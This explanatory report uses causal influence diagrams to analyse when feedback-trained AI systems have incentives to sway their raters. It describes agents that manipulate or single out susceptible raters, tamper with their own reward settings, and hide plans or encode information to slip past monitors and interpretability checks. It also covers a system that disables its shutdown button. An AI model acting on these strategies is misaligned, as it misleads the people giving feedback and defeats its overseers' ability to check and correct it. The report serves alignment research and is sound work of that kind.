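The estimated preference is a collider, so changing the response can raise the estimate without better satisfying the person's true preference. The graph has no arrow from the response to the true preference, so it implies that no response could make the person better off, which is too pessimistic. Adding that arrow would fix this and match the two-answer example, where answer A has a real benefit of 1.

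### Repeated rounds and credit

A reward model is usually frozen for only one round. Raters can label the policy's round-one answers, and those labels then train the reward model for round two. This creates a longer path: round-one answer → raters' state → labels → next reward model → round-two score. If the same people label in both rounds, their state can also carry over directly. Lambert describes a typical data contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and lists as an open question whether repeated labelling shifts the labellers' preferences.

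Whether the policy has an incentive to influence the raters depends on *credit*, meaning which rewards training uses to reinforce which outputs. If training reinforces a round-one answer only for its round-one score, the round-two score is not a utility node for that decision, so the path through the raters ends at a variable the policy is not optimising and there is no incentive. If training reinforces the round-one answer for both scores, the same path ends at a utility node and the diagram admits the incentive, even though the causal facts about the raters are the same.

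A variation on the two-answer example illustrates the difference. Suppose B can sway raters only if an earlier answer has prepared them, for instance by making them distrust sources that contradict B. Unprepared raters give A a 1 and B a 0, and prepared raters give A a 0 and B a 2. A third answer prepares the raters but is otherwise mediocre and scores 0.5 in round one. The round-two reward model learns whatever scores the raters then give.

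| Round one | Round two | Round-one score | Round-two score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Accurate | Persuasive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Preparing | Accurate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Preparing | Persuasive | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

If training credits each answer only with its own score, the policy gives the accurate answer in round one, because that scores 1 and preparing the raters scores 0.5. The raters stay unprepared, so the accurate answer wins again in round two. If training credits the round-one answer with the total score from both rounds, the best plan is to prepare the raters and then persuade them. If a discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the round-two score, the accurate plan scores $1 + \gamma$ and the manipulative plan scores $0.5 + 2\gamma$, so the manipulative plan wins when $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

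*MONA* proves a general version of this result. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum of current and future rewards has control incentives on the states and rewards of all later steps, whereas an agent that receives credit only for the current step has them only on that step. The second agent still has an incentive to sway whoever scores the current step, so this method does not prevent sycophancy in a single reply.

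Standard practice for language models gives an answer no credit for later rounds. In Lambert's description, one prompt and one answer form a complete episode, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. Implementations usually set the discount factor to 1 so that all the tokens (word fragments) in an answer share one reward, but this does not link one answer to the next. Scores summed across rounds would also be hard to interpret, because each reward model's scores are defined only up to a constant.

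Under the standard set-up, the conclusion about a round-one answer is the same as with a frozen reward model. Early answers may still change the raters and therefore the next reward model, but training does not favour them for doing so.

Several departures from standard practice bring the incentive back, such as treating a whole conversation as the episode, which Lambert notes is possible. If training credits the first reply with the rating that the user gives after the fifth, the user's state after the first reply lies on a path to utility, and the model may get a higher rating by winning the user's trust first. Preference training on long conversations often avoids this because people usually label only the last reply, and developers exclude the earlier turns from the training objective.

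Another is to delay the judgement until the consequences are visible. Suppose a developer asks users to rate an assistant after a month and uses this rating as the reward for every reply in that month. Each reply has only one reward, but that reward depends on how the reply affected the user in the meantime. *MONA* notes that its own method can also lead to multi-step reward hacking if the approval for a step depends on its observed outcomes, even though the agent optimises only the current step.

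When an agent keeps learning while it acts in the world, its actions normally get credit for later rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) models an agent whose reward function can change between time steps. In the paper's example, the agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can have the reward function corrected by visiting the user, or flip the reward settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises its total reward changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both.

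The incentive to influence feedback comes from the path that runs from the first action, through the next reward function, to later reward. The paper uses *feedback tampering* to mean influencing the feedback that trains a reward function. An agent has no incentive to do this if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, since changing it cannot increase its reward. The analysis covers agents that learn during deployment. It does not cover training that gathers data and learns in separate phases, as language-model developers usually do, which the paper leaves to future work.

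Developers can also credit early replies with later ratings through the way they select models. Suppose a company trains several versions of an assistant with different recipes, lets each one talk to users for months, and builds its next model from the version with the highest final ratings. The selection credits early replies for their effect on later ratings, even though no reinforcement learning step does. The diagram should therefore treat the choice of recipe as the decision, with a path from the recipe through the users' states to the final ratings. A diagram of the reinforcement learning step alone would correctly rule out an incentive in that step but miss the one in the selection process.

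### Adding an adviser for the rater

Raters may miss errors in a long or technical answer. Proposals known as *scalable oversight* therefore give them help, often from another AI system that points out mistakes and warns of attempts to mislead. With live feedback, the diagram gains a node for this advice, with an arrow from the answer to the advice and another from the advice to the rater's state.

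The rater still reads the answer, so the rater's state is still on the path answer → rater's state → score. The adviser adds a second path, answer → advice → rater's state → score, so the advice now meets the criterion too. A system trained this way may therefore gain by misleading the adviser as well as the rater.

The adviser can nevertheless change which answer wins. Suppose it recognises B and warns the rater with probability $q$, and never warns about A. A warned rater stays neutral and gives B a 0. B's expected score is then $2(1 - q)$ and A's is 1, so A wins if $q > 0.5$. At $q = 0.6$, for example, B averages 0.8 and the optimal policy is to give A.

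The incentive on the rater's state remains at $q = 0.6$, but it now works in a harmless direction. If the policy gives A but the rater has the state that B would have produced, the rater is swayed 40% of the time and A's average score falls from 1 to 0.6, so the score depends on keeping the rater neutral. The incentive disappears from the model only when the adviser catches B every time, because both answers then leave the rater in the same state. The diagram is the same for every value of $q$, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether the adviser is good enough.

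The adviser's success rate also depends on what the policy learns to write. Suppose a reworded version of B is just as persuasive, but the adviser catches it only 20% of the time. The reworded version averages 1.6 points and beats A. If the adviser had been tested on answers from before training, its success rate would have been 60%, and the problem would have seemed solved.

This changes if raters label the data with the adviser's help and developers then freeze a reward model trained on those labels. No path then leads from the current answer through the adviser or the rater to the reward, so the policy cannot adapt to the adviser within a round. At $q = 0.6$ the reward model learns to score A at 1 and B at 0.8, so training now favours A. The reworded version remains a risk if the reward model mistakenly gives it a high score, or if it appears among the labelled answers in a later round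 and the adviser misses it.

The calculations so far treat the adviser as a fixed function. If the adviser is also learning, it has a decision and a utility of its own, and the single-agent theorem is no longer enough to determine the incentives. If, for example, the adviser's reward depends on whether raters find its advice useful, the path from its advice through the rater's state to its reward gives it an incentive to influence the rater too. Scalable oversight relies on the adviser to criticize the system it is checking, but if both systems gain from a rater who is easy to please, they may have reason to cooperate instead.

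### Feedback based on the model's internals

The rater could also receive information about how the model arrived at its answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a neural network performs, and a good enough tool might show that a model was planning to mislead the reader. The rater could then give a low score to an answer that looked fine on its own. The diagram would resemble the one with an adviser, except that the extra information comes from the network's internals instead of the finished answer.

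The rater's state still meets the criterion, since the rater reads the answer and then scores it. Whether the tool's interpretation also meets it depends on which variable the diagram treats as the decision. If the decision is the answer, the network's internals and their interpretation both come before it. No directed path leads from the answer to the interpretation, so the diagram rules out an incentive to influence the interpretation. If the decision is the internals, there is a path internals → interpretation → rater's state → score, so the diagram allows an incentive to make the internals look harmless.

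One way to choose between these diagrams is to ask what would change if developers retrained the system with different feedback. The network's internals would change, because training adjusts its weights to fit the feedback. The final step that turns the network's computations into text would stay the same. The internals should therefore be the decision node, because they are the part that adapts to the objective.

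The two-answer example supports this choice. Suppose two networks both give answer B. In one, the tool detects the plan to persuade, so the rater stays neutral and scores B at 0. In the other, the same plan takes a form the tool cannot read, and the rater scores B at 2. A diagram whose decision is the answer cannot represent the difference between the networks, because their answers are identical. Training favours the network with the hidden plan because its answer scores higher. *MONA* reports a comparable result in an experiment with a monitored scratchpad, where ordinary reinforcement learning taught a language model to encode information that the monitor was supposed to catch.

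A related difficulty arises if a program, rather than a human rater, computes the reward from the agent's internal beliefs. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider this as a way to stop an agent from fooling its own sensors. They find that it works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. They also describe a design that gives the agent no incentive to change how its beliefs represent the world, which at least keeps the relationship between beliefs and reality stable enough to interpret.

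For a language model, developers can remove the path by using the interpretation only to check the finished model. The interpretation then has no arrow to the score, so training does not favour internals that fool the tool. If developers respond to a failed check by training again, however, selection can restore a weaker version of the pressure. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, 45% produce a persuasive model that the tool detects, and 5% produce a persuasive model that it misses. If developers retrain until a model passes, about 9% of the models they accept will be persuasive.

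## Response incentives: adapting to the person who gives the feedback

Instrumental control incentives concern what a system can change with its answer. The answer also depends on what the system knows about the person beforehand. An assistant that can tell beginners from experts can explain things at the right level, and one that can tell gullible readers from sceptical ones can give misleading answers only to the gullible ones. Causal influence diagrams describe both cases with the same concept, the response incentive.

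### What the decision depends on

Everitt and colleagues say that a policy *responds* to a variable $X$ if some intervention $do(X = x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise give

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

A policy responds to $X$ if, in some situation, changing $X$ while holding the noise fixed would have changed the decision. A model has a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$.

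The test for a control incentive varies the decision and compares utilities, whereas the test for a response incentive varies $X$ and compares decisions. When $X$ changes, the agent applies its existing policy to whatever observations result, without replanning in the knowledge that $X$ has been altered.

The definition requires every optimal policy to respond because some optimal policies respond to things that don't matter. Mr Jones, who checks the forecast before watering his lawn, could decide based on whether the newspaper has arrived on days when watering makes no difference. His policy would still be optimal, but so would one that ignores the newspaper, so there is no response incentive on the newspaper's arrival.

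The agent can respond to $X$ only if a directed path leads from $X$ to its decision, and it can control $X$ only if a directed path leads from its decision to $X$. An acyclic graph cannot contain both paths, so no single variable can have both incentives. If a system both adapts to a person and changes them, its diagram therefore needs at least two nodes for that person, one for their state before the answer and one for their state after it. In the content recommender's diagram, these nodes are original opinions and influenced opinions.

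### Requisite observations and the minimal reduction

A path from $X$ to the decision is not enough for a response incentive, because the agent may have no use for what it learns along that path. Value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966, measures how useful an observation is:

$$\text{VoI}(X) = \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}).$$

Here $\mathcal{V}^*$ is the highest expected utility any policy can reach. The first model includes an information link from $X$ to the decision and the second does not. The definition applies only to variables the decision does not affect, since otherwise the new link would create a cycle. This excludes the mood that an answer produces in a rater, though the rater's mood before reading the answer can have value of information.

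The corresponding property of the graph is being *requisite*, like the step count in the fitness app. In symbols, the decision and the other observations must not d-separate $X$ from utility:

$$X \not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

where $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect and $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations. A diagram admits positive value of information for $X$ if and only if $X$ would be requisite after we add the link from $X$ to the decision.

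Proving the "if" half takes more than d-separation. If cheerful raters add a point to every answer, the score depends on their mood, but knowing the mood would not help the system choose an answer. A proof has to construct a model in which the information changes the best decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempt from 1999 missed this step.

The *minimal reduction* of a diagram is what remains after we delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations. A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to the decision.

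The soundness proof starts from any optimal policy and builds a second one that uses only requisite observations. The second policy does what the first would do if the nonrequisite observations always took one fixed set of possible values. Nonrequisite observations add no further information about utility, so the second policy is also optimal. If the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to the decision, no intervention on $X$ can change this policy's decisions. At least one optimal policy then does not respond to $X$, which rules out a response incentive.

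This guarantee is weaker than the one for control incentives, which holds for every policy. If the path from $X$ to the decision is missing only from the minimal reduction, a trained system may still respond to $X$ through a useless link, since its objective doesn't penalise that. Only a diagram with no such path even before reduction rules this out.

The completeness proof uses a model built on a coin flip. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches the coin and −1 if it does not, and it learns about the coin only through an observation that $X$ can switch off. When $X$ is on, as it normally is, an optimal policy matches the coin every time and averages 1. If we switch $X$ off, the decision can no longer depend on the coin, and the average falls to 0. The decisions must therefore have changed, whichever optimal policy the agent was using. The full construction adds more coins for graphs in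 which the information reaches the agent through colliders.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) explains that removing one useless link can make another useless, so a diagram with several decisions, such as the replies in a long conversation, may need more than one round of deletions. Suppose an assistant notices something about a user that helps it choose a clarifying question. If the user's reply to that question cannot improve any later answer, the link from the reply can be removed first. That makes the link from the original observation useless, so it can be removed too.

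### An unobserved cause

Everitt and colleagues illustrate response incentives with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor observes each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and the education affects their grade, but gender affects none of these.

Gender is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction removes its link to the predicted grade. High school is requisite, so the path race → high school → predicted grade remains, and the diagram admits a response incentive on race even though the predictor never observes race. The paper proves that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is *counterfactually unfair*, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions.

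Race has no value of information when the predictor knows the school, because it adds no evidence about the grade. If the university withholds the school, no path from race to the prediction remains, so the response incentive disappears. But race then has value of information, because it provides evidence about the school. If the predictor later gained access to anything correlated with race, it would have a reason to use it.

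An assistant that reads a user's whole message is in a similar position, because the user's age, mood and upbringing may all affect how they write. A diagram with these variables therefore admits a response incentive on each of them. Carey and colleagues suggest a narrower test for fairness, which counts a variable only if it has both a response incentive and value of information. Applied to feedback, this test would exclude traits that affect only the wording of a message, but include a trait such as gullibility, which also affects how the user will rate the answer.

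### Wishes and weak points

Developers often want a system to have response incentives. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) describes a controllable system as, roughly, one whose actions depend causally on its overseer's instructions. A system with no response incentive on its shutdown button has an optimal policy that ignores the button.

But the definition requires only that the decision change, so a system that disables the button when told to shut down also counts as responding. Carey therefore adds further conditions when analysing shutdown. The system is guaranteed not to harm the overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. In their online introduction, Everitt and colleagues likewise say that graphical analysis can determine only whether an agent has an incentive to respond, and they leave the question of when it will respond *appropriately*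 to further work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) is more empirical, installing incentives in an agent while it runs and measuring whether its behaviour changes.

Feedback has the same ambiguity. If a user wants a short answer and asks for one, there is a path wish → message → answer. If a user is easily persuaded and their phrasing reveals it, there is a path susceptibility → message → answer. Both paths go through the same requisite observation, the message, so the criterion identifies a response incentive in both cases. Removing the message from the system's inputs would eliminate both incentives, but the assistant could then no longer do what the user asks. Separating the two cases would require a version of the response incentive that distinguishes between paths, which Carey and colleagues left to future work.

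### Two kinds of rater

The two-answer example has so far had only one kind of rater. Now suppose a share $p$ of raters is susceptible. As before, answer A leaves them neutral and answer B sways them. The rest are resistant and stay neutral after either answer.

| Type of rater | Share | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | $p$ | 1 | 2 |
| Resistant | $1 - p$ | 1 | 0 |

If the system cannot tell which type it faces, A earns 1 and B earns $2p$ on average. The best policy gives everyone B if $p$ is above 1/2 and everyone A if $p$ is below 1/2.

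If the system can see the type, it gives B to susceptible raters and A to resistant ones, however small $p$ is. Its average score is $2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$. The value of the information is

$$(1 + p) - \max(1, 2p) = \min(p, 1 - p).$$

For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, this is the only optimal policy, and changing a rater's type would change the answer they receive. The type therefore has a response incentive.

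Suppose $p = 0.02$ and there are 1,000 raters. If the system doesn't know each rater's type, it gives everyone A and earns 1,000 points. If it does, it gives B to the 20 susceptible raters and earns 1,020. The real benefit to raters falls from 1,000 to 980, with the whole loss falling on those 20 people. A developer who looked only at the average score would see a 2% improvement. A test on 50 randomly chosen raters would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible raters, in which case every answer would be A. Experimenters have seen trained language models single out susceptible users in a similar way.

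Raters can also benefit when the system knows their type. At $p = 0.98$ the information is again worth 0.02 to the system, but without it the system gives everyone B. With it, the system gives A to the 2% who are resistant, so the average benefit rises from 0 to 0.02. Hiding personal information from a system protects people when the system's best single answer for everyone is the accurate one, and does harm when it is the persuasive one.

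The system has a control incentive on the rater's state after reading whether or not it knows the rater's type, but knowing the type changes the incentive's direction. When the system doesn't know the type and $p = 0.02$, it gives A. If raters had the state that B would have produced, the average score for A would fall from 1 to 0.98, so the system gains from keeping raters neutral. When it knows the type, it gives susceptible raters B and gains from swaying them, as in the original example.

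Real systems have to infer the type from clues, so the best policy gives B whenever the clues make it more likely than not that the rater is susceptible. Suppose 90% of susceptible raters and 5% of resistant ones use a certain phrasing in their messages. Among 10,000 raters with $p = 0.02$, 180 susceptible and 490 resistant raters would use it. Giving all 670 B would earn 360 points and giving them A would earn 670, so the best policy ignores the clue. This model therefore has no response incentive on the type, although the diagram admits one.

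A second message can change this. Suppose its phrasing is as informative as that of the first, and independent of it given the rater's type. Then both messages contain the clue for 162 susceptible raters and about 25 resistant ones. B earns 324 points from this group and A about 187, so the system now targets the group. An assistant that remembers past conversations can have a response incentive that no single message would create.

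### The four combinations

The state before the answer may have a response incentive, and the state after it may have a control incentive.

| Response incentive on the state before? | Control incentive on the state after? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Live ratings from raters whose type the system can see |
| Yes | No | A recommender that earns reward for the clicks predicted from a model of users' original opinions |
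| No | Yes | Live ratings from raters whose type the system cannot see |
| No | No | A program checks the answer to a maths problem |

In the maths case, the user's choice of problem affects the answer, but any hints in the message about their mood or beliefs are nonrequisite because the correct solution does not depend on them.

The third combination is untargeted influence. If 80% of raters are susceptible and the system cannot tell which ones, it gives everyone B and earns 1.6 on average. The resistant 20% get a useless answer because the other raters are susceptible.

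The recommender's designers want the second combination, because the system adapts to users' tastes and gains nothing by changing them. A language model trained with a frozen reward model can also have this combination, but it may still target susceptible people. The reward model scores an answer together with the message that prompted it. Suppose the raters wrote the messages themselves, and a sharper clue appears in the messages of 90% of susceptible raters and only 1% of resistant ones. Out of 10,000 raters, 180 susceptible and 98 resistant ones show the clue, and their average score for B is about 1.29, against 1 for A. A reward model that learns these averages scores B higher whenever the clue is present. New users whose messages contain the clue then get B, although their reactions no longer affect the reward. If other people had judged the answers, the clue would not have indicated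 how easily the judges could be swayed, so the ratings would not have contained this pattern for the reward model to learn.

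## What the human node stands for, and when influence through it is manipulation

The diagrams so far have used one node, the rater's state after reading, for everything about the rater that an answer can change. The change could be a new outlook on life, a false belief about a single answer or a passing good mood. An incentive to change someone's outlook is more worrying than an incentive to cheer them up, but the two look the same in the diagram unless the modeller gives outlook and mood separate nodes.

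### Four candidates for the node

*Lasting preferences* are what the person cares about both before and after the rating session. *Beliefs about the output* include beliefs about whether an answer is true or complete. *Momentary judgement* is the opinion the person forms while rating, which depends partly on mood and tiredness. The *recorded label* is the number or choice used in training. Preferences and beliefs have arrows to judgement, and judgement has an arrow to the label.

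| Node | What an incentive on it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting preferences | The score depends on how the system changes what the person wants | A feed that turns a casual viewer into a devoted one |
| Beliefs about the output | The score depends on what the system leads the person to think of its answer | An answer with an invented citation |
| Momentary judgement | The score depends on how the system changes the person's opinion, by whatever means | A joke that puts the rater in a generous mood |
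| Recorded label | The score depends on how the system changes the record, with or without the person | An agent that edits the file of ratings |

With live feedback, an incentive to influence the label is unavoidable, because the label is the reward. This incentive is harmless as long as the label can change only through the rater's judgement. It becomes a problem when there is a second route, as there was for the grid agent that could flip its own reward settings. An incentive to influence the rater's judgement is also unavoidable, since feedback that didn't depend on the rater's opinion of the answer would be useless. The rater's beliefs about the output also have to change, because the rater has hardly any before reading it.

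A modeller can reasonably assume that one answer to a maths problem does not change the reader's lasting preferences. The diagram then has no arrow from the answer to those preferences, which rules out an incentive to influence them. The same assumption would be hard to defend for a feed that someone scrolls through every day for a year.

Merging nodes can change whether a diagram admits an incentive to influence the human. Suppose the rater learns a fact from an answer, but the fact doesn't affect the score. The rater's preference for short answers affects the score but never changes. If the rater's knowledge of the fact and preference for short answers are separate nodes, neither lies on a directed path from answer to score. If the modeller merges them into one node called "the rater", that node lies on such a path, and the diagram admits an incentive that no accurate model of the situation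 could have.

Whether there is an incentive in a particular model can also depend on how finely the modeller divides the person into variables. Suppose the best answer makes the rater trust the system, which adds a point, and also raises the rater's expectations, which removes a point. Resetting both leaves the score unchanged, so there is no incentive on the pair. Resetting trust alone lowers the score by a point, so there is an incentive on trust. The reverse can happen if the answer produces both trust and a good mood, and either would be enough to earn the same extra point. Resetting only one then leaves the score unchanged, but resetting both loses the point.

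It is not obvious where to draw the boundaries between these nodes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) points out that an AI system may not divide a person into preferences and beliefs as people do. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone's mental state, even if that is the result.

### Informing and misleading

Suppose a rater reads a correct but surprising answer. Without an explanation, the rater would disbelieve it and score it 0. With an explanation, the rater understands it and scores it 1. If we keep the explained answer but give the rater the belief that the unexplained answer would have produced, the score falls from 1 to 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the rater's belief. For the persuasive answer B in the two-answer example, the same kind of change lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the incentive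 exists there too. In both cases, the answer influences the label through the rater's belief and judgement.

Adding a node for the accuracy of the rater's belief does not separate the two cases. Accuracy depends on the belief and on the facts, but it has no arrow to the label unless the rater checks the answer before scoring it. Without that check, the diagram rules out an incentive to influence accuracy, because the system gains from what the rater believes whether or not the belief is true.

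Some systems need this kind of incentive to be useful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Its purpose is to change what students believe, and it has an incentive to do so.

### Splitting the belief in two

A common way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation is by how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) explains that persuasion can use reasons the person consciously evaluates, whereas manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid scrutiny. A modeller could therefore draw two belief nodes, one for what the rater concludes from the evidence in an answer and one for what the rater concludes from anything else, such as a confident tone.

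The graphical criterion allows an incentive on both nodes because both lie between the answer and the label. The split could still help a designer who wants to measure the two effects separately or reward only one, but the designer would have to decide which beliefs belong in which node.

True evidence can mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. Your belief that flying is dangerous comes from evidence, so it would go in the node for legitimate influence. By contrast, graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking may give a smoker no new information but do not seem clearly manipulative. A system's confident tone can even be evidence, if the system tends to sound confident when it is right.

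The two effects may also be impossible to separate. Suppose answer B scores 2 points and sways the rater only because it combines selective facts with a confident tone. Resetting either the belief that came from the facts or the belief that came from the tone lowers the score by 2 points. The two effects add up to 4 points, more than B's whole score, so no part of the score can be attributed to either alone.

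### An experiment on raters' beliefs

These diagrams assume that changing a rater's beliefs changes the label. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this for beliefs about what the system being trained can do. Such beliefs should matter to a careful rater. For example, if a self-driving car is likely to make mistakes, it is safer to train it on cautious driving than on fast manoeuvres that it may copy badly.

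The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. A control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, for example, one car overtook a slow driver and the other stayed behind.

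Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks and other filters, and the researchers randomly dropped a few more to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those the person was extremely confident about. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious videos more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

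The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which the paper calls small. Ignoring ties, if we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the study does not establish which video changed people's labels.

The confidence filter is a weakness because a video of a crash could change how confident people feel, and the filter would then keep different kinds of answers in different groups. The researchers defend the filter by arguing that low-confidence answers on online platforms often come from people who are not paying attention.

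The study supports the arrow from belief to label, but because the experimenters chose the videos, it doesn't show that a trained system would learn to exploit that arrow. It also illustrates how informing and misleading raters can use the same path. A crash video informs raters if the car often crashes and misleads them if it almost never does. Dandekar and colleagues likewise treat showing raters the system's behaviour as honest calibration if the examples are representative and as manipulation if someone selects them to steer the labels. Telling the two apart requires comparing the videos with how the car usually drives.

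Leaving raters' beliefs alone can make training worse. In a simulated grid with artificial raters, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater assumed it did. An agent that never moved at random earned an average return of 7.92 when the rater knew this, and 3.49 when the rater assumed 10% random moves. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four cases. The researchers therefore recommend showing raters unfiltered samples of the current system's behaviour before they label. This deliberately adds an arrow from the system to its raters' beliefs. As with repeated rounds of labelling, the arrow creates an incentive to influence those beliefs only if training credits the sampled behaviour with the labels that follow.

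### The rater as a decision-maker

So far this report has treated the rater as a fixed function that turns an answer into a score, but people who give feedback have their own aims. A *multi-agent influence diagram* represents this by giving each agent its own decision and utility nodes.

Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, uses such diagrams to define a manipulation incentive. An agent $M$ with decision $D_M$ and reward $R_M$ has one over a target $T$ if the diagram contains two paths:

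$$D_M \dashrightarrow D_T \to R_M \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_M \to R_T.$$

The path on the left is the usual criterion for a control incentive, applied to the target's decision. The path on the right means the agent can affect the target's own reward, which gives the target a reason to respond.

To apply Ward's definition to live feedback, we can treat the score as the rater's decision and the answer's real benefit as the rater's reward. Both paths are present whenever the rater scores the answer and the answer matters to the rater, so even an assistant that only gives accurate answers has a manipulation incentive in this sense. The definition covers influence through another agent's choice, whether or not that influence is objectionable.

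Treating the rater as a decision-maker also has a drawback, because analyses of games usually assume that every player reasons well. A perfectly rational rater who knew that the model always gives B would learn nothing from reading B and would score it 0. The two-answer problem arises because real raters lack this knowledge or reason badly, so a diagram with a perfectly rational rater leaves out the weakness that B exploits.

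Ward is mainly concerned with a setting where several people each have an AI assistant that learns what they want by watching them. This learning relies on signalling. The person knows their preferences $\theta$ and acts on them, but the assistant sees only the action. Information travels along the path $\theta \dashrightarrow D_H \dashrightarrow D_B$, from the preferences through the human's decision to the assistant's. Another agent that can change the human's action can therefore change what the assistant learns.

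Suppose Ann and Ben share two workbenches, and each has a robot. Ben prefers the bench by the window. His robot does not know this, so it watches which bench he chooses on the first day and sets up his tools there for the next ten days. On the first day, Ann's robot covers the window bench with boxes. Ben takes the other bench, his robot concludes that he prefers it, and Ann has the window bench to herself for ten days. If each of those days is worth 1 to Ann and moving the boxes reduces her payoff by 1, her robot gains 9 by interfering.

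Both of Ward's conditions hold. Ann's robot affects Ann's reward through Ben's choice and then his robot's choice, and it affects Ben's reward directly by blocking the bench he likes. Yet Ben's preferences have not changed, and he has no false beliefs. He chooses sensibly from what is available, but his robot treats the choice as evidence of his taste and draws the wrong conclusion. If his robot took the blocked bench into account, it would learn nothing from the choice, and Ann's robot would gain nothing by interfering.

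*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) proposes having each assistant assume that all humans have similar reward functions. Ann's robot would then treat Ben's free choice as evidence of what Ann wants, and covering the bench would destroy that evidence. Commenting on Ward's (2022) online summary of the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the proposal a temporary solution at best. Once the robot has learned all it can about Ann's preferences, it gains nothing more from watching Ben and again has a reason to interfere. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false.

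Raters can also try to influence the system by misreporting their preferences to pull the trained policy towards what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods do not prevent this, and that a single strategic rater can push the policy arbitrarily far from what is best for everyone. Any method that removes the reason to misreport must, in the worst case, perform $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of raters.

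### Manipulation as intentional and covert influence

A narrower definition of manipulation should exclude the accurate assistant. Carroll and colleagues quote one from Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as intentional and covert influence on someone's decision-making that exploits its weaknesses.

1. Training on a person's feedback creates an incentive to influence that person.
2. A system that optimises well will act on the incentive, so its influence will be intentional.
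3. The objective does not penalise covert means, and these may be the easiest way to raise the score.
4. Such a system may therefore manipulate the person.

One possible remedy is to design systems that do not try to influence certain parts of a person, since by this definition they cannot manipulate those parts.

Carroll and colleagues point out that an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to act on the incentive because it has had too little training or data, and a language model may imitate manipulative text from the internet even if its objective never specifically rewarded manipulation. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

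Another question is whether influence must cause harm to count as manipulation. Changing organ donation forms so that people are donors by default greatly increases the number of donors, mostly because people rarely change a default. Some would call this manipulation for a good cause, while others would say that it does harm by bypassing people's own decisions. If harm is required, someone has to decide which changes in a person are harmful. Designers must make the same judgement to choose a "delicate state", the part of a person that they do not want a system to influence deliberately.

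### What makes influence intentional

The second premise depends on what it means for a system to intend something. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea. If an agent does something in order to affect $X$, it should lose its reason to do it once $X$ is settled. Formally, an agent that takes action $a$ intends to affect $X$ if

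$$\mathbb{E}[U_a] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}[U_{a',\,X_a}].$$

On the right, the agent takes another action $a'$ but $X$ has the value that $a$ would have given it. $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ is a reference set of alternative actions that the modeller chooses. $X$ may be a set of variables, since people often act for several reasons at once. To exclude side effects, no smaller set may pass the test.

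Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's but make it more specific. In their version, an agent intends a particular outcome in particular circumstances, and only if its decision caused that outcome according to its own model of the world. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends this even though it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it does not.

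Intention and the instrumental control incentive share a graphical criterion, but they can differ in any particular model.

| | Instrumental control incentive | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Keep the decision and give $X$ the value from another decision | Change the decision and keep $X$ at its actual value |
| Policies it concerns | Every optimal policy | The policy the agent follows |
| Influence that lowers the agent's utility | Can count | Does not count |
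| Causal model | The modeller's | The agent's own beliefs, in Ward and colleagues' main definition |

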